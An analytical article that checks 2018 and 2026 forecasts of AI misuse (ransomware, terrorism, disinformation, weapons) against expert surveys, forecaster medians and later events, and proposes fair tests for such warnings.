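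In the ransomware scenario, AI first helps large companies find flaws in their own software. A year or two later, criminals adopt the same methods and demand €300 from each of tens of millions of people. The NCSC and the FBI described nothing like this in their warnings of late 2026. But the scenario gets one important detail right. Fully patched computers mostly resist the attack while older phones and household gadgets don't, and the NCSC now expects a similar divide. Criminals may have much better open-weight models by the end of 2027, so such an attack may still happen, but later than in the scenario.

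The terrorism scenarios have held up worst. In one of them, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb follows other robots into a German ministry and kills the finance minister. Islamic State had used human-piloted drones to drop explosives before 2018, so only the autonomy would have been new. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, argues that many feared uses are still hypothetical. A robot assassin is not cheap, reliable or easy to adapt, which are the qualities terrorists have historically preferred in technology.

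None of the scenarios that Brundage and colleagues published in 2018 has a terrorist asking a chatbot for advice, as former Boko Haram members say their group did. They did expect AI to give unskilled people the abilities of skilled attackers, but their example was a rifle that aims itself. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, opens with a case in Montreal, where police arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he may have used AI in the planning. Even if he did, that doesn't show that AI gave him an ability he lacked.

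The voter scenario cannot be tested because outsiders rarely see private messages and, as CREST found, have no agreed way to measure their effect. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalising an argument hardly made it more persuasive, which suggests that the authors were worried about the wrong feature.

The 2018 report predicted the direction of change better than its timing. Other experts at the time also expected changes too soon. The report cites a survey of people at Black Hat, a hacking conference, in which 62% expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. If the deadline is the coming decade instead of five years, the impostor and the AI-assisted hack both came early, and the deadline for the ransomware and the robots is February 2028.

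The claim that AI would expand existing threats has held up much better than the claim that attacks would become finely targeted and hard to trace. The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 were mostly broad, easy to notice and familiar in method, and Microsoft and CrowdStrike still linked some of them to particular groups.

None of the 2018 scenarios involves a pathogen or a chemical weapon, so their record is no help in judging the most serious part of the June 2026 warning.

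### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

The study covered 24 risks, but experts rated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave one set of ratings assuming that governments and companies add no new protections, and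 another assuming that they take practical, cost-effective measures.

These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | No new protections | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
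| False information that AI spreads inadvertently | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Weapons and cyberattacks is the only category purely about misuse, though AI with dangerous capabilities could also cause harm through misuse. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and deliberate disinformation third, with 22.1%.

Without new protections, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, says in the University of Queensland's announcement that people would consider such risks intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. But engineers can base their estimates for a reactor partly on records of how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has similar records for AI catastrophes.

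The method may also have pushed the numbers up. Someone who had no idea and split the points evenly among the five levels would give catastrophe 20%, very close to the two highest figures in the table. The experts clearly didn't all do this, because their answers differed between risks and leaned towards the severe end of the scale. But people who see five boxes tend to put something in each, which may help explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, even with practical measures.

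The figures are also means, so a few very high estimates can raise them a lot. If nine experts say 5% and one says 95%, the mean is 14%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was.

A financial catastrophe may also happen without any single disaster. The experts were judging harm over five years, so many smaller losses could apparently add up to the $100 billion threshold. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and five such years would exceed it. But AI would have to cause most of those losses, and only a small share of the 2025 losses came from complaints that mentioned AI.

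### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asking all three groups the same questions. It reports medians, which a few extreme answers can't distort.

One question was about the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters usually consider extreme outcomes much less likely than experts do, so their higher figure is some evidence that the experts weren't exaggerating. But fifty deaths is not an extreme outcome, and 24 years is a long time.

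Both groups thought that, if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance of it happening by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. For the experts, that implies about a 16% chance by 2031 (62% × 25%). The 272 experts in the other study gave a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks alone would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher and both groups in the first study were considering every way AI might cause harm. The financial thresholds were the same, which may explain part of the gap, but the estimates are still hard to reconcile. If one has to choose, the lower figure deserves more weight, because superforecasters with a record of accuracy gave a similar answer.

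The forecasters considered accidents as well as misuse. They most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

For larger disasters, the answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The survey described a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which by 2030 it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period at these levels:

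| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The forecasts of cybercrime are much easier to check. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow, or $31 billion and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even in the rapid scenario, losses would grow by an average of about 22% a year, slightly less than the 26% rise in 2025. If they kept growing at 26%, they would pass $83 billion in 2031. But experts were very uncertain, and gave a one in four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in 2031 in the rapid scenario.

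Experts and superforecasters in the survey also gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count the order because both models were already out. But the government was clearly restricting a model, which shows how much a forecast's score can depend on its wording.

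### Nine predictions about terrorism

The Belfer Center's paper of 15 October 2026 is a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine a failure and work out how it could have happened. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack that uses AI for cyber, biological or chemical harm. Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, co-wrote the paper.

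Pazzanese (2026) interviewed another author, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* He defined a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, thresholds that some AI laws also use. Casper considers the type of harm and the type of model fairly easy to predict. The harm would probably be biological, chemical or cyber, because those are the risks that most worry companies and government institutes. The attackers would probably use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

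The prediction about models is hard to disprove. It would fail only if the attackers used a closed model with good safeguards, and after an attack hardly anyone would call that model's safeguards good. To test it properly, someone would have to rate the safeguards of every leading model before an attack.

The prediction about the type of harm is more likely to be wrong, since most terrorists use guns and bombs. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news site, argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The evidence from Boko Haram and the GAO's tests supports this, because both involved explosives. The first major attack in which AI plays a part could easily be a bombing that kills 60 people, though it would be hard to show that the bombers needed AI.

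The nine predictions are about how an attack would happen, so nobody can check most of them until one does. They are still useful because a real attack could contradict them.

### Who counts as an expert?

People who worry about a risk are more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it. Saeri and colleagues, who let people nominate themselves, acknowledge this. Of the 826 experts they invited through the two channels they could track, 163 completed the survey. Experts who thought the risks were overblown may have been less willing to rate them over three rounds.

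The warnings also share authors. Casper and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 report, both co-wrote the 272-expert study. Many of that study's authors also took part in it as experts. Two people can't have moved the averages much, but the three publications are not independent of one another.

Specialists in terrorism tend to be calmer. Broekaret and Clarke, who study how extremists use AI, share Subrahmanian's wariness of dramatic forecasts. They think naive optimism and predictions of pandemonium will both look wrong in hindsight. A panel of terrorism specialists would probably have given lower figures for weapons. These specialists know more than AI experts about what terrorists want but less about what the next model will be able to do, so a good panel would include both.

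### Rare events and averted harm

A few quiet years provide very little evidence about the risk of rare events. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a major AI-enabled attack at 5% a year and another puts it at 1%. The chance of five years without an attack is 77% if the first expert is right and 95% if the second is, so five such years would favour the second estimate only slightly. A single attack in that time would favour the first much more strongly, but a society has to decide how to prepare before it has that evidence.

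A good warning can also prevent the harm it describes. Brundage and colleagues expected limits on access to powerful AI to emerge "in response (hopefully) to reports such as these", or else after a serious attack or scandal. Amodei and Clark's company later restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. If that prevented many attacks, counting only attacks would make the danger seem exaggerated.

The same reasoning can make a bad warning impossible to disprove, because any attacks can be taken as proof that it was right, and a lack of attacks as proof that the defences worked. One way round this is to look at things that defences don't change much, such as what a model can do with its safeguards removed or how many people try to misuse it.

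False alarms can also do harm. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that dramatic warnings about technology helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that officials are now repeating the mistake with AI. It is hard to show how much those warnings mattered. The official commission on the 9/11 attacks partly blamed a failure of imagination, which suggests the opposite lesson. But money and attention are limited, and a government that prepares only for an AI-made pathogen could neglect the threat from people building ordinary bombs.

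### A fair test of the June 2026 warning

The warning is that AI "could" strengthen criminals, terrorists and hostile states, and no outcome can prove that false. A fair test would replace it with separate claims about each threat, written down in advance, with a deadline such as June 2028 and judges who have no stake in the answer. It would also have to measure how much more dangerous AI makes attackers, rather than how much they use it, because their use will grow along with everyone else's.

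| Threat | Would support the warning | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Successful break-ins rise, and full investigations of a random sample show that AI did much of the work | AI's share rises, but successful break-ins don't |
| Fraud | Losses grow fastest in the kinds of scam where investigators find the most AI | Losses grow just as fast in scams without AI |
| Disinformation | AI-made falsehoods reach and convince more people than other falsehoods about the same events | They are more numerous, but reach and convince no more people |
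| Biological and chemical weapons | Novices with current models do much better at harmless laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet | A trial large enough to detect a doubling in success finds no sign of one |

Researchers can run the laboratory test without waiting for an attack, but it would have to be bigger than Active Site's. If about 6.6% of novices complete all the tasks without AI, as in that trial, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI. That is about four times as many as Active Site had. At the same cost per person, the trial would cost about $8 million.
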